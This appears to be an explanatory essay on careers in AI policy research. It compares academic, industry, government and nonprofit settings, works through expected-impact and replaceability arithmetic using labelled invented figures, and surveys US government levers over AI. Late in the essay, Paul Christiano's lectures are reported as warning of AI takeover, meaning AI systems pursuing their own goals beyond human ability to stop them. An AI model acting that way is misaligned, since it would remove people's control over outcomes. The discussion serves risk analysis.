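# Academic, Industry and Government Careers in AI Policy Research: Where Do Researchers Have the Most Influence?

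## What AI policy researchers do and the four places they work

AI policy research is analysis meant to inform government and company decisions about artificial intelligence. A legislature may require developers to test a system before selling it. A trade ministry may stop chipmakers from exporting their best chips to a rival country. A company has to decide whether a new model is safe enough to release and which requests it should refuse. Researchers study the technology, law and politics around these decisions, then propose a course of action or critique someone else's proposal.

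Much of the published advice on careers in the field comes from Miles Brundage, who has worked at OpenAI, two universities and the US Department of Energy. Brundage (2024) takes AI policy to cover decisions by both "public and private actors", and divides work on it into research, implementation and engagement. For limits on chip exports, research includes estimating how far a ban would slow the targeted country, implementation includes writing and running the licensing scheme, and engagement includes hearing out chipmakers and briefing legislators. The three often mix. People on an AI company's "trust and safety" team, for example, mostly do implementation, with some research and engagement.

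AI strategy is the part of AI policy research that asks large, long-range questions, such as how to avoid a dangerous race in which developers skimp on safety for fear of losing their lead. In *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists* (Wiblin, 2017), Wiblin asked what work in this area needed doing. As an illustration, Brundage described a possible bargain in which developers would get access to the latest breakthroughs or computing power only if they accepted safety monitoring, though he said nobody had worked out the details. The term "strategy" is itself used loosely, and *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* (Maas, 2023), a survey of the field's vocabulary, lists five competing definitions under that heading.

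### One piece of work from each setting

A researcher's setting is their type of employer: a university, a company, a government or a nonprofit. The work is quite different in each.

University researchers mainly produce papers. For *Real-world gaps in AI governance research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2026) started with 9,439 papers on generative AI, systems that produce text, images and the like. They used the 1,178 on risk and reliability to compare the output of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with that of leading universities such as MIT and Carnegie Mellon. A company would find it awkward to run such a study on itself and its rivals. The study was also slow to appear. Its sample ends in March 2025, but the peer-reviewed article came out in 2026, and the leading models change every few months.

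Think tank staff write shorter pieces for officials and put the summary first. For example, analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington estimated the size of the US AI workforce when few good figures existed for workers without PhDs. They picked 54 occupations from the government's list whose members build AI products or could do so. These occupations had 14 million workers in 2018, about 9% of US employment. Because the count uses official job categories, civil servants can check or update it.

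Other institutes focus on companies. In 2025, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) studied how independent reviewers could check whether AI companies follow their safety frameworks, the published policies that state which AI capabilities or risks trigger which safeguards. These jobs can pay well. In 2026, Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* listed a GovAI research fellow position at £84,000 to £103,500 in London, or $134,500 to $170,000 in Washington.

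The policy work that outsiders see most often from AI companies is model documentation. Many developers publish a "system card" or "model card" with a new model, describing what staff tested, the risks they found and the safeguards they added. Outsiders don't see most of what a policy researcher does in a day. As a manager at OpenAI, Brundage spent his time meeting colleagues about research and product releases, reading other teams' updates on the office messaging system, meeting people from outside the company, writing internal memos and commenting on drafts. Before that, he had run single projects from start to finish, which typically took months.

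Government researchers help write binding rules or the documents that lead to them. When a US agency drafts a rule, its staff must specify what the statute left general, such as who has to comply, above what threshold and from what date. *AI policy in the US government*, a review by the careers advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes the work as getting details right, handling politics between agencies and drafting language that holds up. It argues that this work is often a bigger bottleneck than finding good ideas.

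Much government writing on AI is done before any rule is made. In 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* after four workshops with experts in law, economics, AI technology and safety. Effective Altruism advertised a position in the California Department of Technology that runs from May 2026 to June 2027 and pays $90,000 to $110,000 a year. The researcher will pull together the views of interested parties, contribute to reports for the legislature, and advise on the safety and transparency of the most advanced models.

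### Why nonprofit institutes belong in the count

People usually present the career choice as academia, industry or government, leaving out civil society, and sometimes they leave out government too. Brundage noticed that people who came to him for advice asked about industry and academia but rarely about government or civil society, and he thought they should ask about those too. *Levers of Power in the Field of AI* (2025) divides the field into the same four sectors, which it calls academia, civil society, government and business.

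Leaving out nonprofits would exclude most of the employers that career advisers recommend. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research* names fourteen organisations: three think tanks, eight research nonprofits and three government bodies. It discusses AI companies in one cautious paragraph without naming any, and has no separate heading for universities. The list reflects one adviser's priorities and includes 80,000 Hours' main funder, as the article discloses.

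Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists 45 organisations that do non-technical work on AI safety, mostly governance, research and advocacy, and estimates that they have 489 full-time staff. About 85 of these people work in three government bodies, 33 in three university centres and 20 in two companies. Almost all of the other 350 or so, who make up about seven in ten of the total, work in nonprofits.

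The nonprofits' share is surely too high for AI policy research as a whole. McAleese searched for organisations with an AI safety focus, so his count leaves out a law professor who writes about AI liability, as well as everyone at Anthropic. Readers made the same complaint under his post. One, who works at a Cambridge centre in the table, said that McAleese had also overcounted, crediting the centre with 25 staff when perhaps a quarter of its work bore on advanced AI. Still, even if he missed several hundred academics, the nonprofits would remain one of the largest employers in the field.

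The settings also overlap. CSET belongs to Georgetown University but operates as a think tank, and 80,000 Hours lists it as one. RAND is a nonprofit that does contract research for US agencies. A nonprofit institute is best understood as a think tank, research institute or advocacy group that works outside universities, companies and government, though a few organizations fit two categories.

### How the question arose, and how the answer shifted

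In 2017, when the field was tiny, Brundage wrote *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, a long careers guide for 80,000 Hours. He was then at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that closed in 2024. He split the options by time horizon. For research on short-term problems, such as who pays when a driverless car crashes, he saw no clear frontrunner among institutions or sectors. The best place depended on the topic, the details of the post and, for government jobs, the applicant's citizenship.

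He thought governments typically did not lead in developing new policy ideas for the long-term problems that much more capable AI would bring, although this might change as officials came to see what AI meant for security and the economy. He listed eight places that did serious long-term work and considered the list nearly complete. Three were AI developers (DeepMind, Google Brain and OpenAI) and the rest were university centres and think tanks. He could name government offices that might do such work, but he was not sure which would be best.

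He advised people who wanted to carry out policies to aim instead for the highest relevant post they could get in a government or a major AI company, because senior people there would make the decisions as the technology matured. The guide thus gave different answers to people who produce ideas and people who apply them, and much of the later disagreement about where to work comes from confusing the two.

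Carrick Flynn, who recruited for the same Oxford institute, took the second answer further a few months later in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*. He argued that nobody yet knew which policies to want, such as whether there should be a national AI laboratory or strict liability for accidents. Until a handful of unusual thinkers had untangled such questions, he wrote, most talented people could contribute little directly. He advised them to build skills, get into positions of influence, especially in the US federal government, and be ready to act once the direction was clear. The post is now labelled "No longer endorsed".

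By April 2024, Brundage regarded his own old career advice as "basically obsolete" because the employers had changed. OpenAI had not existed when he started out, Anthropic was only a few years old, and until very recently governments had far fewer AI posts. A few years earlier, being on the inside had mostly meant working in industry, but now it could also mean working in government. He therefore stopped treating the sectors separately and grouped industry with government, and academia with civil society, his term for advocacy groups, think tanks and other nonprofits.

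| What the researcher gets | Industry and government | Academia and civil society |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Early and inside: companies know the technology best, governments know what is politically feasible | Less access to the newest technical developments |
| Nearness to decisions | Close to day-to-day decisions | Comment and criticism from outside |
| Choice of topic | Narrower, since the work should help the employer decide | Wider, above all in academia |
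| Publishing | Harder, since readers may take a paper for the employer's official position | Easier |
| Reputation | Informed, but in industry hardly neutral | Relatively impartial |
| Resources | More pay and computing power | Less of both |

This is a rule of thumb from someone who has seen several of the settings, and it is not based on measurement. Brundage wrote it while he was employed at OpenAI, which he left later that year, and he warned that his experience probably biased him. The settings within each pair also differ. His remark about neutrality concerns industry, and he does not extend it to civil servants. On the outside, he recommends academia to people who want deep scholarly understanding and care less about the details of carrying out a policy, and civil society to those who want to follow public opinion, shape debate or campaign.

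The row on information matters more than it may seem because research has to be timed well. It can come too early, when it is too abstract for any particular decision-maker to use, or too late, when it is specific but the decision has been made. Political scientists use the term "policy window" for the short period in between, when a decision is open to outside ideas. Insiders can see a window coming, but a professor may learn of it from the news while the relevant paper still needs another six months of work. Brundage's best suggestion for outsiders is to try new systems constantly and to write short, informal pieces as well as long ones.

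### What counts as influence

A researcher has influence when their work changes a decision, a text or an agenda. A company may decide to delay a release because of the research. Lawmakers, regulators or companies may use a definition or threshold from it in a bill, an agency rule or a safety framework. A committee may hold a hearing on a subject it had ignored, which changes the agenda even if no law follows.

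A policy change can count as influence even if it is a bad one. In an example from 80,000 Hours, the US Congress responded to the opioid epidemic with major laws in 2016 and 2018, but deaths kept rising through 2022, partly because the laws dealt mainly with prescriptions while illegally made fentanyl was driving the increase. The staff who shaped those laws still had plenty of influence. Judging whether a policy is good is harder in AI, because people disagree about the aim as well as the means. Some want strict licensing of advanced models, while others think it would entrench a few large firms. A measure of influence that counted only good policies would mostly reflect the politics of whoever was measuring.

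*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* distinguishes between "levers" and "pathways". A lever is a tool that a key actor, such as a government or a leading developer, can use directly to shape how AI turns out. A pathway is a means by which everyone else persuades, induces or obliges that actor to use its levers in a particular way. Officials and company staff work close to the levers, though junior employees may not control any. Professors and think tank analysts depend on pathways and use them to convey influence in several forms, including technical findings, personal contacts and proposals that a minister or an executive could adopt as they stand.

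Changes of this kind are hard to trace to a person. 80,000 Hours warns that even after a government has enacted a policy, it is usually difficult to tell whether a given piece of research made a difference. Brundage points out that many policy documents list no authors, or carry the name of a policymaker who drew on unnamed staff, and that one person's contribution may be part of one section in a much longer text. Counting citations and bylines will therefore tend to overstate the influence of universities and institutes, whose researchers sign their work, and to leave out internal memos that changed a manager's mind.

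## How to compare the impact of two jobs

Crediting a policy to one person is hard even years afterwards, so nobody can say beforehand exactly how much influence a job will bring. Someone choosing between two jobs can still split the question into parts, put a rough number on each and see which parts drive the ranking. The quantity they want is counterfactual impact, the difference a person makes compared with what would have happened had someone else held the job. For a job near policy, it comes to:

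> impact = chance of getting the post × chance of a policy window while there × size of the change × share that would not have happened anyway − expected harm

The first four parts are multiplied because a job does no good if any of them is zero. An official may spend ten years in the right office while the legislature never takes up AI. An adviser may write an excellent memo for a minister who had already decided to do what it recommends. Harm is subtracted at the end because people can also do damage, for instance by drafting a testing rule with a loophole that lets the riskiest systems through.

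### An example with invented numbers

In this example, a researcher could try for a senior government post or a university post. A size of 100 means one large change, such as a sound testing law where there would otherwise have been none. The numbers are invented only to show how the arithmetic works.

| | Government | University |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting the post | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Chance of a policy window while there | 0.30 | 0.05 |
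| Size of the change | 100 | 100 |
| Share that would not have happened anyway | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Product | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The government post and the professorship have equal expected impact in this comparison. The government post is six times harder to get, but the person who gets it is six times more likely to be present when a decision can be influenced. The professor's chance is low because outsiders often hear about these opportunities too late.

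Halving any one input breaks the tie. If the chance of getting the government post is 0.05, the government job's score drops to 0.75, half the university's. If the professor's chance of catching a window is 0.025, the university's score drops to 0.75 and the government job's is twice as high. Candidates can't tell a 5% chance from a 10% chance by studying their own CVs. If each of the four inputs might be half or double the figure in the table, the government score could be anywhere from about 0.09 to 24.

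Using 100 as the size of the change for both jobs also favors the university. 80,000 Hours reports a warning from several experts that much AI governance research may prove useless, which would be a reason to lower that figure for research posts. Counting harm, however, lowers the government score more. In its review of US government work, 80,000 Hours lists a higher risk of accidental harm than in most other governance careers. If the expected harm is 0.3 for government and 0.1 for the university (also invented figures), the scores become 1.2 and 1.4.

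Two jobs that tie before the researcher applies can differ in value once both offers arrive, because the chance of getting each post is then 1. At that point, government is worth 0.30 × 100 × 0.5 = 15 and the university only 2.5. The better plan is therefore to apply for both and take the government job if it is offered. That plan has an expected value of 1.5 from government plus 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 from the university, or 2.85 in total. Trying the university first, and government only after a rejection, gives 1.5 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 2.1. In practice, offers rarely arrive together and applications take time, but people who rule out a job because they probably won't get it are often making a mistake.

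In both columns, the chance of getting the post and then meeting a window is 3%, so about 97 of every hundred people who followed either plan would change nothing. 80,000 Hours similarly guesses in *Working in US AI policy* (2019, revised 2023) that the median person working on AI policy will have little social impact, but it recommends the career because the few successes could be very large.

The same guide gives figures for the first input. A deliberately simple model, in which only federal employees in Washington are promoted to the Senior Executive Service (the managers just below the president's political appointees), implies that the average Washington employee spends 6% of their career in the Service. Nobody spends a whole career at that level, so the chance of ever reaching it must be higher than 6%. The guide also assumes that a typical entrant has about a 10% chance of reaching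 a senior role. Its target is at least 20 senior officials who understand advanced AI, so by its reasoning perhaps 200 people should start on this path.

The guide gives no number for the chance of a window. A person has to be in the right part of government when the decision comes, which takes either luck or a good prediction of which agency will win the dispute over who is in charge. 80,000 Hours' later guide to US institutions, *The US AI policy landscape*, also treats windows as unpredictable and advises readers to prepare for them.

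### Two researchers and two posts

So far the comparison has considered only one researcher. But good posts are few, other people want them, and one person's choice affects which posts are left for others. Suppose an AI company and a government office each need one researcher, and A and B are the only candidates. The invented figures below show how much each candidate would accomplish in each post.

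| | Company | Government |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 |
| B | 6 | 2 |

Suppose researcher A would produce 10 units of work at a company and 8 in government, while researcher B would produce 6 at the company and 2 in government. A is better than B at both jobs and does best at the company, but A should take the government job. Together they would then produce 8 + 6 = 14 units, compared with 10 + 2 = 12 if they swapped. Moving A from the company to government loses 2 units of A's work, while moving B loses 4 units of B's, because B would achieve little in government. Economists call this comparative advantage, which depends on the other people and jobs available and so may not lie in the job a person does best.

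A can reach the same answer without adding up totals, by asking who would do the job otherwise. In government, A would do 8 where B would have done 2, a difference of 6. In the company, A would do 10 where B would have done 6, a difference of 4, so A again adds more by taking the government job. This way of reasoning is called replaceability. The two methods agree because 8 + 6 > 10 + 2 can be rearranged as 8 − 2 > 10 − 6.

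The 6 and the 4 rank the two jobs correctly but understate what A would contribute. If A left the field, B would take the company post, nobody would fill the government one, and the total would be 6. Compared with that, A adds 8 by going into government (14 − 6) and 6 by joining the company (12 − 6). Government still leads by 2. Subtracting a replacement's work gave lower figures because it ignored the fact that the government post would be empty without A.

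### Where the argument comes from

David Ricardo made comparative advantage famous in 1817 with the example of English cloth and Portuguese wine. Portugal could make both with less labour than England, but both countries still gained when Portugal specialised in wine and bought its cloth from England. Gregory Mankiw's textbook *Principles of Economics* applies the idea to people. The basketball player LeBron James can mow his lawn in two hours, but he could earn $30,000 in that time by filming a commercial. His neighbour Kaitlyn would need four hours, in which she could earn $50 at McDonald's. Kaitlyn should mow the lawn even though James is faster, because she would give up less income to do it.

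Replaceability entered career advice through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014), the philosopher William MacAskill imagined Sophie, a doctor who saves ten lives a week working for a charity in a poor country. Charity jobs are competitive, so if she turned hers down, someone slightly less efficient would take it and save perhaps nine, which means Sophie makes a difference of one life a week. He argued that she could do more good by taking a high-paying job and giving away much of her salary, because whoever would otherwise hold that job probably wouldn't donate.

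MacAskill's estimate also multiplied guesses. He supposed that a graduate's donations might pay for two workers at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one that would have hired the graduate, and that half of the graduate's own charity work would have happened anyway. Donating would therefore do 2 × 10 × 2 = 40 times as much good as working at the charity. He conceded in a footnote that replacement can be considerably more complicated in real cases.

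80,000 Hours, which MacAskill founded with Benjamin Todd, made replaceability one of its first key ideas and then backed away from it. Its article *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) gives three reasons why a person's true impact may be close to their apparent impact. The employer may fail to hire anyone else at that salary. The top candidate may be much better than the runner-up, as employers often report. And the runner-up goes to work somewhere else. Even if half of a large benefit would have happened anyway, the other half is still large. The article ends with an apology, because the organisation feared that its earlier, simpler account of replaceability had put some people off jobs at high-impact organisations, including 80,000 Hours itself.

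*Which ethical careers make a difference?* (Todd, 2012), a thesis on replaceability, had already given the third reason. It rejected the simple subtraction because each replacement sets off another. If a researcher takes a job on a Senate committee, the runner-up may go to a think tank, and the person who would have had the think tank job may go to a law firm. The researcher's impact is the sum of all the changes along that chain. We can work out the full impact in the example of A and B because the chain has only one link, but a real applicant usually doesn't even know who the runner-up is.

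People have also used replaceability to excuse harm. Someone offered a well-paid post at an AI company may worry that the company is making the world more dangerous, but naturally think, "If I don't take this job, someone else will." 80,000 Hours rejects this argument in most cases because the replacement might do less damage and a harmful job can spoil a person's character and reputation. Also, most moral theories that look beyond consequences hold that it is wrong to shoot someone even if a hitman is about to do it anyway. There is therefore a case for counting expected harm in the formula at close to full value, rather than discounting it for replaceability as one does the benefit.

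### What can go wrong with the sum

Adding A's output to B's assumes that units of influence in a company and in government simply add together, which may not be true. 80,000 Hours tries several rules for combining two people's work in an appendix to *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* The table applies four of these rules to A and B, plus a fifth that counts only the better piece of work.

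| How the two outputs combine | A in government, B in company | A in company, B in government |
|---|---|---|
| Added | 14 | 12 |
| Square roots added (diminishing returns) | 5.3 | 4.6 |
| Multiplied (each is useless without the other) | 48 | 20 |
| Squares added (increasing returns) | 100 | 104 |
| Only the larger counts | 8 | 10 |

Multiplication suits a case in which a company produces safety test results and a government office has to understand them before it can act. Putting A in government is then clearly better, because B would be a bottleneck there. The last two rows reverse the ranking. They fit a case in which an outstanding proposal is adopted in full and a merely good one is ignored, as sometimes happens in policymaking. So A needs a view about how influence works before using the table of individual outputs to choose between the jobs.

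The sum also assumes that B will react to A. If B already holds the government job and intends to stay, A's choice is between the company and nothing, so A has more impact at the company. In trade, prices coordinate such choices because a country with a comparative advantage in cloth finds cloth more profitable. 80,000 Hours points out that people trying to do good have no such prices to guide them. Salaries in AI policy are a poor substitute, since they reflect an employer's revenue more than the public value of the work. 80,000 Hours therefore advises people to start with the job in which they would do the most good on their own, and to adjust only when they learn something definite about the other candidates.

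It is hard to judge from outside an organisation how much you would add to it. In 2022 a recruiter for the Centre for Effective Altruism complained of applicants who were world experts on their own company's obscure database and thought it was their "comparative advantage" to stay there. *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at*, the resulting post, argues that they had considered only what they could supply, not what anyone needed. An organisation may need a middling graphic designer more than the world needs another hour of database tuning. The recruiter recommends applying and letting the hiring manager compare, because only the hiring manager has seen the other candidates. The post concludes that the idea of comparative advantage misleads people more often than it helps them.

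That verdict seems too harsh on the theory, which the database experts had misunderstood, but the practical advice is sound. 80,000 Hours suggests asking employers how much the applicant would accomplish, how much the next-best candidate would, and what the other candidates would do if rejected. To get a number, it suggests asking what yearly donation the organisation would accept in place of the hire. A nonprofit can answer that, but a ministry can't and may not be allowed to discuss other candidates at all, so government applicants have to work with less information.

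People also misjudge their own abilities. Those whose friends are all unusually good at research conclude that they aren't researchers, though they may be excellent by the standards of the wider field. *Comparative advantage in the talent market*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls judging oneself against inconsistent groups a common error. External results are better evidence than introspection. One software engineer who commented on the recruiter's post kept failing to get engineering jobs at effective altruist organisations but kept winning small prizes in their writing contests, and began to suspect that writing was the better option. For policy research, 80,000 Hours recommends that people write responses to existing work and send them to others in the field, but for not much more than a month unless they get funding or real encouragement.

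An adviser with a large audience can change the odds of getting a job by publishing them. The estimate of 200 entrants for 20 senior posts holds only if about 200 people act on it. If 2,000 do, the average chance of a senior post drops from 10% to 1%, and the government score in the first example falls from 1.5 to 0.15. A larger pool should yield slightly better officials, but each extra applicant adds little. 80,000 Hours makes the same point in its guide to US AI policy, though it thought the field was still a long way from that stage.

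### Career capital and the time left to use it

Most jobs matter partly for the jobs they lead to. Career capital is the skills, contacts, credentials and reputation that make later jobs possible or more effective. 80,000 Hours advises people early in AI governance careers to build career capital and wait rather than aim straight for a particular high-impact post. In its article on comparative advantage, it includes career capital in a formula that it calls very rough: long-term impact is the sum of career capital and the role's impact, multiplied by the sum of the person's general fit with the job and their fit relative to others in the same community.

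Considering the later jobs a position could lead to can reverse a comparison between settings. The 2019 guide to US AI policy mostly argues for government work, yet it generally recommends a policy job at a leading AI company over a similarly senior one in Washington. One reason it gives is that someone with policy experience at such a company could probably move into government fairly easily later, and would know more about AI on arrival. This was an adviser's judgement, not a finding from career records.

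The value of career capital depends on how long there is to use it. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a graduate can start now as a junior analyst and produce 2 units a year, or spend three years on a law degree and then produce 5 units a year. If the important decisions about AI are over after three years, the analyst has produced 6 units and the law student none. After five years, both have produced 10. After ten years, the law student has produced 35 and the analyst 20.

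The graduate doesn't know whether the decisions will be over in three years or in ten. If those are the only two possibilities, the law degree has the higher expected value unless the three-year case is more than 71% likely, so a serious chance of a short deadline isn't enough to rule out the degree. The threshold falls to 56% if each unit of work counts double in the three-year case.

*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) is a self-described rough note by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. It compares three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: the end of 2027, of 2035 and of 2045. It recommends multiplying the probability of each date by the "leverage" a person would have if that date proved correct. Early dates favour plans that people could carry out at once over slow ones, such as backing a candidate for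 state office who might reach national office a decade later.

Longer horizons also allow resources to grow. Forethought puts the past growth of the effective altruism community at 10% to 25% a year, which over ten years would make it 2.6 to 9.3 times as large. It also estimates that the future would be worth 30% to 50% more if automation came by 2035 instead of 2027, provided people kept control, because society would have more time to handle other dangers. So a person who could cut the risk of losing control by one percentage point in the 2035 case would need to cut it by up to 1.5 points in the 2027 case to do as much good. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately could probably have that much more effect in the 2027 case, and that funders probably couldn't. The estimates depend on Forethought's judgements about matters such as China's future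 influence, and different judgements would give different ratios.

Paul Christiano gives one of the gloomiest recent answers to how likely the short case is. He was a researcher at OpenAI and headed safety at the US government's main AI agency. He now runs the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), a transcript of lectures he gave in Toronto that November, he sees "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and humans can no longer stop them.

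He was speaking for himself and not for OpenAI. He thought the odds would be about even if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could, but he hopes they won't. He considers any number a subjective opinion because no model exists that could produce one, and he thinks much of the risk lies beyond the three years. In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). He has since grown more worried. In two months his estimate of the chance that AI progress would keep accelerating rose from a half to about two thirds. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) quotes him as seeing no evidence of a slowdown in the next four years.

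If Christiano is right, the time for useful policy work is shorter than three years in the worst cases, because the decisions that would prevent a takeover have to come before it. In those cases, someone who joins a government at the bottom now would probably still be junior when the window closed, and their chance of a usable window would be close to zero. But Christiano's September figure of 15% is far below the 71%, or even the 56%, in the law degree example, so a graduate could accept it and still choose the degree. The figures measure different things, since governments could settle the main rules without any catastrophe, but a high risk within three years doesn't by itself imply that everyone should drop long-term plans.

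Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take a quite different view from Christiano in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They also call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organisations change slowly, and that this will set the pace at which AI transforms society. New drugs, for example, will still have to go through years of clinical trials, however fast AI discovers them. Their view builds on *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), which compares AI with electricity and the internet. If they are right, there will be years of work in reforming institutions, and someone who first takes a law degree or rises slowly through a ministry would still have time to influence policy.

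The disagreement depends largely on whether AI can soon do AI research by itself. Christiano cites a benchmark of freelance projects, each about ten hours long, on which the share of acceptable AI work rose from under 2% to around 40% in a year. He also cites mathematics, where he thinks AI made more progress in October 2026 than the field had made in the previous decade. Kapoor and colleagues reply in effect that AI has improved much more on tasks where success is easy to check than on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers. Mathematics fits their account well, since a computer can check a proof, but the freelance projects fit it less well, because human judges have to decide whether a client would accept the result. The agents in the paper-writing test will soon be out of date, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat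 it with newer models.

The impact of a job depends partly on when the major decisions about AI will be made, and people have to choose a job before they know. 80,000 Hours (2025) has narrowed its work to advanced AI because it thinks most of the best ways to do good with a career now lie there. But in a May 2026 interview, Todd told Qureshi (2026) that not everyone needs to bet on the shortest timeline. He sketched three scenarios, ranging from AI that outperforms people at most tasks by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and contrasted a senior government official with a new graduate. The official already has the contacts and authority to act on a decision next month, and gains little from further training. The graduate has almost no influence over decisions in the next two years, but has a great deal to gain from training if the decisions are ten years away.

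## Government posts: what they can decide and how researchers enter and leave

A senior official can act within a month because the post carries powers that a new graduate's does not. In the US government, the main powers over AI are drafting executive orders, writing agency rules, preparing bills, setting budgets and testing models. A researcher's analysis can affect each of these, but usually at an early step that the public never sees.

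### Where analysis can change the text

A president can use an executive order to tell federal agencies how to use their existing powers, without asking Congress. Staff in a White House office usually write the first draft, other agencies send comments, and Justice Department lawyers check that the order is legal. Analysis matters most in the first draft, when someone has to choose figures such as the threshold in President Biden's October 2023 order, which required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Once several agencies have commented, people mostly argue about wording and who is in charge. A later president can easily revoke an order, as President Trump did with Biden's on his first day back in office in January 2025.

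About 2,000 people work in the Executive Office of the President and steer an executive branch of roughly three million, but most of them can't order an agency to do anything. *The US AI policy landscape* (80,000 Hours, November 2025, since updated) distinguishes formal powers, such as the legal authority to fund or regulate, from informal ones, such as setting an agenda or brokering a compromise. For example, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy brought agencies together to discuss AI risks and helped shape how they used their resources, although it didn't control their budgets.

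Informal power often depends on whether one senior person is willing to listen. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, didn't deal with AI day to day. But she took seriously the Treasury secretary's worry about what Anthropic's Mythos model could do to the financial sector, and she helped reopen contact between the White House and the company.

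Agency staff have more control over details. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which chips American companies need a licence to export, and to which countries. Its staff set technical thresholds, such as a limit on how fast a chip can exchange data with other chips. In October 2022 the bureau restricted sales to China, and Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, versions of its best chips with connections slowed to just under the limit. The bureau tightened the thresholds a year later. An analyst who could predict Nvidia's response would have been most useful before the first rule came out. Most agencies have to invite comments on a proposed rule before they finish it, but this bureau can put an export rule into force first and take comments afterwards.

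In Congress, committee staff do much of the drafting. They have usually settled a bill's definitions before markup, the meeting where committee members vote on amendments and decide whether to send the bill forward, so an analyst needs to reach them before then. Staff in a member's personal office have less say over the wording, and they also have to answer constituents and cover many other subjects. Since stand-alone bills seldom pass, staff often attach a provision to a bill that Congress has to pass, such as the annual defence authorisation. This gives the provision another chance to become law, though opponents also get more chances to weaken or delete it.

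The budget limits what officials can do with their other powers. Each year the president proposes how to spend roughly $6 trillion, and Congress sets the final amounts. An official can best argue for a new testing programme while the agency is working out its request, months before the president's proposal becomes public. The appropriations committees then decide whether to pay for it, and 80,000 Hours thinks people underrate those committees as places to work on AI. In 2024 federal departments spent about $11 billion on autonomous military systems, about 160 times the $69 million they spent on national AI research institutes.

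Scientists at a small Commerce Department centre test unreleased models from companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. They shape the evidence by choosing which dangers to look for, how intensively to test the model and how to word the results. But they work by agreement with the companies and can't block a release, so their findings matter only if a company or a more powerful official acts on them.

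Other parts of the same department can compel companies to comply. In June 2026 the Commerce Department temporarily imposed export restrictions that affected Anthropic, and the company's models went offline that month. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) put much of the blame on personality clashes between officials and the company. A source close to Anthropic said the company had not refused to resolve the issue, and a White House official said the government's "hands were tied". Whoever was right, technical advice has less effect when the people who should act on it aren't getting along.

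State governments have some of the same powers and use them faster, partly because one party often controls the whole legislature. California passed a law in September 2025 that makes large AI developers publish their plans for preventing catastrophes, and New York followed with its own transparency law. State offices have fewer technical staff, so one capable person can have more influence there than in Washington. But Congress could override state AI laws, as it considered doing in 2025. That December, Trump signed an order that aimed to weaken them through lawsuits and conditions on federal money.

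### The 80,000 Hours advice and its drawbacks

80,000 Hours lists five kinds of institution as the best places to influence US AI policy: the White House, federal departments, Congress, major state governments, and think tanks and advocacy groups. *The US AI policy landscape* gives readers five heuristics for choosing among them, which are to build career capital early, work backwards from the AI problems they think most important, look for institutions with real formal or informal power, prepare for policy windows, and choose work that suits them. Working backwards, someone worried about criminals misusing AI might work on liability rules or insurance, while someone worried about AI escaping human control might work on mandatory safety tests.

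Building career capital can conflict with being ready when a chance to shape policy arises. 80,000 Hours thinks a congressional internship, though much of it is spent answering phones, may help a career more than an AI-focused job that brings fewer contacts and skills. But it also advises people who expect the main decisions within three to five years to move into AI work sooner. It suggests a job on a congressional staff as one compromise. Such jobs often require only a bachelor's degree, and a strong performer can go from intern to an influential policy role in two or three years. It generally advises against a PhD for a policy career, because a doctorate can take six years or more and is rarely worth it outside academia and a few technical niches.

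80,000 Hours offers three rules of thumb for Congress: the Senate usually matters more than the House, committees more than personal offices, and the majority party more than the minority. These are best guesses based on how the institutions work, not on data about which staff changed which bills. 80,000 Hours also warns that an office's culture and the particular job can matter just as much.

In its 2026 review of US government work, 80,000 Hours lists several drawbacks. Nearly all jobs in Congress are partisan, and so are the political appointments at the top of agencies. A donation to one party can shut a person out of posts under the other. Political appointees tend to have more influence than civil servants, but they leave when the administration changes. Staff in both branches work long hours, commonly 60 or more a week in Congress while it is in session. Job security is low and colleagues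 change often, so people repeatedly have to rebuild the relationships that made them useful.

The review also warns that government staff could do harm by accident. They could tie AI safety to one political camp and make it easier for the other to dismiss, reassure the public that someone is managing a risk when nobody is, or hold back a technology that would have done a lot of good. It argues that such mistakes are worse in government because a bad policy is much harder to reverse than a misguided think tank report. This is true of laws but less true of executive orders, which the next president can quickly cancel, so someone worried about accidental harm has more reason to hesitate over a job drafting bills than one drafting orders.

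The review argues that people in fairly junior posts can make a big difference because decision-makers defer to experts, but it recommends against a low-level civil service job as a first step because promotion takes so long. Both points can hold if the influential junior posts are on committees or specialist teams whose advice senior people need. Senior people may never ask for advice from someone at the bottom of a large department.

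### Government institutes for testing AI

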